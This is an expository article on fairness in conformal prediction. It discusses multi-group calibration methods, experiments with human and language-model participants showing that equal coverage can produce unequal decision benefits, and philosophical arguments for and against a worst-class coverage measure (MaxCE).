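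### One set that works for every group

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) considers a different problem, in which the groups are known in the calibration data but a new person's group is unknown. For example, race might be recorded in a research dataset but unavailable in the clinic.

The basic solution is to build a separate set for each group and return every label that appears in any of them. The combined set always contains the one calibrated for the person's own group, so every group reaches the target coverage. Coverage also holds for any mixture of the groups, so a hospital would not need to recalibrate if its patient mix changed. If all the groups use the same score, the method is equivalent to applying the loosest group threshold to everyone.

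These sets can be much larger than necessary, so Yang and Jin work out what the smallest valid ones would look like. If the true probabilities were known, the best rule would add up each label's probability in every group, giving more weight to the groups that are hardest to cover for that input, and include the label if the sum exceeded a fixed cut-off. Their method, MDCP, learns the weights from training data and uses the sum as a shared score. Errors in the weights make the sets larger but do not invalidate the guarantee.

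In simulations with six classes and three groups, MDCP and the basic solution both reached 90% coverage in the worst group, but MDCP's sets were 34% smaller on average. Yang and Jin also tested MDCP on satellite photographs from six regions of the world, where its coverage came close to 90% in the worst region. Sets calibrated only on a region with plenty of data, such as the Americas, had far too little coverage elsewhere.

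MDCP's guarantee concerns the coverage shortfall itself, unlike the limits on gaps between groups. As with classwise calibration, any one calibrated system can still have a positive MaxCE.

### What studies of people report

Yang and Jin also used data on medical service use from a large US health survey, with white and non-white people as the two groups. Calibrating on one group could leave the other below the target coverage. MDCP brought coverage for the worse-covered group close to 90% without using race at prediction time, and its intervals were shorter on average. The outcome was numeric, so this experiment tested prediction intervals rather than sets of classes.

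Vadlamani and colleagues describe an earlier example in which Lu and colleagues (2022) calibrated a system for detecting malignant skin conditions separately for different groups of patients.

None of the four main studies of groups discussed here uses MaxCE. Vadlamani and colleagues report the largest gap or the worst ratio between groups. Zhou and Sesia report coverage for the group they made hard to predict, and Xu and colleagues add their version of worst-slab coverage. Yang and Jin come closest, since they report coverage in the worst group, which can be subtracted from the target to get MaxCE over groups. All four studies test new methods on existing or simulated data rather than audit a system that a hospital or lender uses.

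## Does a small worst-case gap make a classifier fair?

MaxCE measures coverage. Getting from there to a verdict of fairness takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Coverage is the benefit that prediction sets give people.
2. Every class has a claim to that benefit.
3. The worst-served class comes first.
4. A class has no further claim once it reaches the target.

None of these four claims holds in every use, and experiments have cast real doubt on the one about coverage. If all four did hold, a MaxCE near zero would be enough to make a classifier fair.

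### Equal coverage and unequal decisions

A prediction set usually goes to someone who then has to pick one label. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They recruited 600 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, from 20 options (the groups were four categories of apparent age: under 25, 25 to 65, over 65 and unknown)
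- name the occupation of the subject of a short biography, from 10 options (women and men)
- name the emotion an actor expresses in a recording, from eight options (women and men)

Each task had 200 participants, split evenly among four treatments. One treatment offered no help. In the other three, participants saw prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, built by standard calibration, by separate calibration for each group, or by the average-k method, which lists every label above a single probability cut-off. They also saw the stated coverage and could choose a label outside the set. Each person answered 20 practice questions and then 50 that counted, for a total of 30,000 counted answers.

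Cresswell and colleagues report the benefit of a set as an odds ratio. If people without help are right 60% of the time, their odds of being right are 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.37 raises those odds to about 2.06 to 1, or 67% correct. A ratio below 1 means the sets made people less accurate. The estimates account for each question's difficulty and for each person answering many questions.

| Group | Average-k | Standard calibration | Calibration by group |
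|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings, women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings, men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

The disparity measure maxROR is the highest odds ratio in a task divided by the lowest. A value of 1 means that every group benefited equally. The next table compares maxROR with the gaps between groups in coverage and in average set size.

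| Task and treatment | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | maxROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photographs, standard | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by group | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies, average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies, standard | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by group | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
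| Recordings, average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Recordings, standard | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Recordings, by group | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Compared with standard calibration, calibrating by group brought the groups' coverage closer together on all three tasks but increased the disparity in decisions. The likely reason is that sets must grow to raise coverage for a group that is hard to classify, while sets for an easy group can shrink, often to a single label. People do best with short sets, so the easy group gains most. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead, because across their experiments the disparity rose with the difference in set size and showed no clear relation to the difference in coverage.

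The data don't fully support that advice. On the biographies, the average-k sets were nearly the same size for women and men, yet the disparity was as large as with calibration by group. The apparent harm to older people is also uncertain. They appear in 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so the odds ratio of 0.91 is based on roughly 160 answers per treatment and could easily be noise. Like MaxCE, maxROR depends on extremes, so it is inflated in small samples, and Cresswell and colleagues report it descriptively, without a significance test. The best evidence is that the ordering was the same on three unrelated tasks.

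### A language model in place of the participants

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models. A model received the question and a prediction set, and answered four to eight times. Using models made it cheap to test more methods, with 60,000 answers for the biographies costing 82 cents. They reused the three tasks and added a fourth, predicting which of ten income brackets a person in US census data belongs to. The people in this fourth task were divided into five racial groups.

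They compared five methods: standard calibration, calibration by group, clustered calibration of labels, clustered calibration of groups, and backward conformal prediction, which limits the size of the set and lets the coverage level vary. The table gives maxROR as a percentage above 1, so 10 means the sets improved one group's odds 10% more than another's.

| Method | Photographs | Biographies | Recordings | Incomes |
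|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| By group | 37.7 | 8.1 | 79.2 | 17.5 |
| Clustered labels | 13.5 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Clustered groups | 14.5 | 12.5 | 110.3 | 23.1 |
| Backward | 8.5 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 19.7 |

In lines fitted to the five methods' results on each of the four datasets, disparity rose with the set-size gap and fell as the coverage gap widened. Each line has only five points, and methods that narrow one gap tend to widen the other, so the lines can't show which gap drives the disparity.

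The study is also weaker confirmation of the human experiments than it seems. On the three shared tasks, calibration by group was more unequal than standard calibration for the language models, as it was for people. But this ordering depends on a statistical adjustment for how often the model picked a label from the set. Without it, the biography result reverses, with a maxROR of 27.4% for standard calibration and 9.9% for calibration by group. Liu and colleagues justify the adjustment partly by this mismatch with the human results, so the agreement partly reflects their choice of method. They did check that letting the adjustment differ between groups leaves the rankings unchanged, but that does not address whether the adjustment should be made at all.

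Noise is a problem here too. For standard calibration on the photographs, maxROR was 9.0%, but its average over 1,000 bootstrap samples was 23.4%. The published error of 0.38 points seems to measure only the precision of that average. If so, individual samples varied by about 12 points.

The photograph results show that MaxCE can improve while decisions get worse. In this table, MaxCE is calculated across the four age groups, and the last two columns give the language model's accuracy.

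| Method | MaxCE | Average set size, older | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set | – | – | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| Standard | 0.054 | 2.91 | 69.5% | 85.8% |
| By group | 0.010 | 4.31 | 65.4% | 87.1% |
| Clustered labels | 0.029 | 3.12 | 72.9% | 87.4% |

Calibration by group had the lowest MaxCE, but it removed nearly all the benefit for older people, and none of them got a single-label set. Clustering the labels gave higher accuracy than either alternative in all four age groups, though its sets were larger on average than those from calibration by group. The difference in MaxCE between standard calibration and calibration by group comes from four photographs of older people, so the accuracy figures are more interesting.

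Liu and colleagues partly explain why label clustering works. They prove that the set-size gap between two groups is at most the sum of three quantities: how much set size varies between labels in one cluster, how much it varies between clusters, and how much it differs between the groups for the same label. Using more clusters reduces the variation within each one but leaves less data per threshold. On the biographies and the recordings, the gap between women and men was smallest with two clusters. Clustering was designed to even out class coverage, so a developer who wants a lower MaxCE over classes does not have to make outcomes less equal between groups.

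### What coverage still does

Equal benefit is no safer a standard than equal coverage, because groups can benefit about equally when none of them benefits much. On the income task, calibration by group had a slightly lower maxROR than standard calibration, but it raised the language model's accuracy only from 14.7% with no set to 14.9%, compared with 20.4% under standard calibration. On the biographies, backward conformal prediction had a maxROR of only 0.3%, but it raised accuracy by less than half a point.

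Equal set size has an even simpler flaw. Software that lists {normal, concussion} for every patient has a set-size gap of zero between any groups, even though it never lists haemorrhage.

Set-size gaps also depend on the mix of cases in each group. Suppose women's sets average 1.6 labels for simple scans and 4.2 for complex ones, and men's average 1.5 and 4.0. Women's sets are larger for both kinds of scan, but if 80% of women's scans are simple and only 40% of men's are, women's overall average is smaller, at 2.12 labels compared with 3.00 for men. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in US census data, comparing women's and men's sets at each level of education and at several coverage targets. They found 69 to 94 sizeable reversals, depending on the year. After they reweighted the data so that women and men had similar profiles, at most one remained.

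How much coverage matters depends on what the user does with the set. In their plant study, Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users. An expert always recognises the true label if it is in the set, so the expert's accuracy equals coverage. A guesser picks a label from the set at random, so the guesser's accuracy also depends on set size. For one endangered species, measured coverage was zero with standard calibration and 100% with both classwise calibration and the prevalence-adjusted score. The expert would therefore do equally well with classwise or prevalence-adjusted sets. The guesser would be right about 0.1% of the time with the classwise sets, which held 781 species on average, and 14% of the time with the prevalence-adjusted sets, which held about seven.

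They also simulated mixtures of the two. Classwise sets worked well only if the user was mostly an expert. Prevalence-adjusted sets gave the worst-served species higher accuracy than standard calibration did, but gave the best-served ones slightly lower accuracy. The simulation doesn't account for the effort of checking a set, and even an expert needs time to check 781 plants.

The best argument for coverage is that it limits how accurate anyone who relies on the set can be. Participants in the human experiments chose a label from the set about nine times in ten, so leaving out the true label would usually have led to a wrong answer. Average coverage in those experiments was near 90%, and the groups differed by at most 11 percentage points. The results show that closing a moderate gap with larger sets can backfire, but they provide little evidence about a class with 50% coverage or none,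 where MaxCE is most useful.

### Whose claim is it?

Ding and colleagues (2023) wrote that sets with the target coverage in every class are "effectively 'fair' with respect to all classes". Cresswell and colleagues cite this as an example of treating equal coverage as sufficient for fairness. That is a little harsh, since the original puts "fair" in quotation marks and is about classes, not protected groups. But the phrase does raise the question of what fairness to a class could require.

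If 50.8% coverage for water jugs is unfair, it must be unfair to a person, since a misclassified jug isn't harmed. When the class is a disease, the people affected are easy to identify, because everyone with a haemorrhage belongs to the class and bears the risk of a miss. Class coverage is then coverage for a group of people defined by their illness instead of their sex or race.

Averaging coverage over classes is reasonable when the same people bear the misses in all of them, but much harder to defend when each class consists of different people. Someone who uses an app to label holiday photographs meets many classes, so good coverage of flamingos helps to make up for bad coverage of water jugs. If all users photograph the same mix of things, they all get the same overall coverage, however much it varies between classes. But a patient with a haemorrhage is not helped by the 96% coverage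 of normal scans.

Poor coverage of the same class can be a serious fairness concern in one use and not in another. A blind person who relies on a camera to find drinking water has good reason to complain if the classifier often misses water jugs. Plants are an intermediate case, since misnaming a plant does it no injustice, but conservation depends on records of rare species. Ding and colleagues warn in the plant study that if an app never suggests a rare species, users may confirm the common lookalike instead. Those labels are then used in the next round of training, which makes the rare species even harder to identify.

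An auditor should therefore ask who is affected when prediction sets omit the true class before treating a high MaxCE as unfair. On ImageNet, a high MaxCE is mostly a sign of poor engineering. In medicine, the objection to counting classes equally is weaker, but a class can still be too coarse. In the earlier example, coverage for "haemorrhage" reached the target overall but not among women.

### Priority for the worst-served class

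The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed the difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They could not estimate their chances of ending up in any particular place, they would care little about gains above a secure minimum, and some places might be intolerable. He concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position was best, a rule called maximin.

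Someone choosing diagnostic software without knowing which illness they will get might reason in the same way, but a hospital knows roughly how common each illness is. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that people with an equal chance of every position should choose the highest average. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls excluded small-scale decisions from the maximin rule and gave a doctor's treatment of patients as an example. The difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, so it supports MaxCE only by analogy.

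Machine learning has its own version, minimax group fairness. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021), by Diana, Gill and colleagues, look for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimize, over models h, the largest error_g(h) of any group g.

Diana and colleagues minimize the highest group error by training a model, giving more weight to the groups with the highest errors, and repeating. This differs from equalizing error rates because one group may have a lower error than another, as long as that doesn't raise the worst group's error. Choosing the prediction sets with the lowest MaxCE at a fixed average size follows the same logic, except that raising a class's coverage above the target has no effect on MaxCE.

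The most serious difficulty arises when one class's coverage can hardly be improved. Harsanyi described two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under absolute priority for the worse-off, the second patient gets the drug. The same choice can arise with classifiers. Suppose a system handles 100 equally common conditions with a 90% coverage target. One condition has 10% coverage, nine have 60% and ninety have 92%. For the same increase in set size, the hospital can raise either the worst condition to 20% or the nine conditions at 60% to 80%.

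| Measure | Now | Help the worst condition | Help the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCE | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Worst-tenth coverage | 55% | 56% | 73% |
| Average under-coverage | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Average squared shortfall | 0.0145 | 0.0130 | 0.0073 |

With 100 patients per condition, the first option covers 10 more patients and the second covers 180 more. Only MaxCE ranks the first option higher. If the hospital could identify patients with the hopeless condition, a defender of MaxCE could sensibly reply that it should send them to a specialist instead of using the software, and apply MaxCE to the rest. But these patients come in without a diagnosis.

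Rawls discussed a lexical version of the difference principle, which would first make the worst position as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on. This would give some credit for gains outside the worst class. Martinez and colleagues similarly rule out any solution that could be changed to help one group without harming another. Both rules break ties sensibly, but they would still give up a large gain for the nine conditions to get a small gain for the worst one.

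Squaring the shortfalls is a better compromise because it gives more weight to worse-served classes without giving them absolute priority. A higher exponent gives them more priority. With an exponent of 3, helping the nine conditions still scores better, but with 4, helping the worst one does. The choice of exponent is a moral judgement that calculation can't settle, but stating the exponent makes that judgement explicit. Worst-tenth coverage is easier to explain, though its cut-off is arbitrary and it treats all classes within the tenth alike. Another option is to weight the classes, as with the endangered plants.

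The other drawback is larger prediction sets, as with classwise calibration. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) makes this criticism of a method that must cover the worst local subset of the data around each input.

If overall coverage is held fixed instead, narrowing a gap lowers coverage for other people. Gao and colleagues calibrated separately for women and men and found that coverage for the two sexes still differed by 16.1 points within one occupation. Their method shifts the scores to narrow such gaps while keeping each sex's overall coverage at the target. It cut the largest gap to 9.0 points and added only 0.012 labels to the average set, but it lowered coverage in better-served cells by up to one point.

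They also prove a limit on how much any method can shrink the gap under these rules. Suppose women have lower coverage than men among surgeons, who make up 5% of the women, and higher coverage than men in occupations that make up another 50%. If women's coverage in those other occupations may fall by at most one point, this frees half a point of women's overall coverage, enough to raise coverage for female surgeons by 10 points. Coverage for male surgeons may also fall by one point, so the gap can shrink by at most 11 points. A small loss of coverage for everyone else can help a group in need more when that group is smaller, which is a fairly good argument for giving it some priority, even if absolute priority goes too far.

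### Is the target enough?

MaxCE does not count coverage above the target, which fits the view that justice is about everyone having enough. Harry Frankfurt defended that view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). For prediction sets, it is hard to decide how much coverage is enough. The usual 90% target is a convention from experiments, and nobody derived it from what patients are owed. At exactly 90% coverage, the software would still miss four of the hospital's 40 haemorrhages, and those misses would add nothing to MaxCE.

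Setting the same coverage target for every class also treats all misses as equally bad. Suppose that missing a haemorrhage does 50 times as much harm as missing a concussion. If both have 90% coverage, the expected harm from misses is 50 times as high for patients with a haemorrhage. To equalise the expected harm with concussion still at 90%, haemorrhage would need 99.8% coverage, and classwise calibration would need at least 499 labelled haemorrhages to set a finite threshold at that level.

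Listing a wrong diagnosis also does harm. The software currently covers 26 of the 40 haemorrhages, and reaching 90% means covering ten more. Suppose this also adds "haemorrhage" to the sets of 192 of the other 960 patients, who then each get a needless check. If a missed haemorrhage is 200 times as bad as a needless check, the change prevents as much harm as 2,000 needless checks would do, and causes only 192. For a mild condition where a miss is only four times as bad as a check, it would prevent the harm of 40 checks and still cause 192. MaxCE would fall by the same amount in both cases, but only the first change would reduce total harm.

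A hospital could drop coverage targets and decide which diagnoses to list directly from the harm of each kind of error. If a miss is m times as bad as a needless check, the hospital should list a diagnosis whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + m), which is about 0.5% for the haemorrhage and 20% for the mild condition. This rule minimises expected harm if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but they are often least reliable for rare conditions. A coverage guarantee doesn't depend on their accuracy, so it is more practical to use the harms to choose a separate coverage target for each class, as the framework of Sadinle and colleagues allows, and then calibrate to reach it.

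People who use the same system may disagree about the targets. In the plant study, Ding and colleagues say that the general public mostly wants the app to be right about whatever they photograph, while ecologists care more about rare and endangered species. With a common target, nobody has to rank the classes or defend the ranking. If the targets differ by class, someone other than the developer should set them before the test. Otherwise the developer could erase a 25-point shortfall for haemorrhage by lowering its target from 90% to 65%, which wouldn't help any patients.
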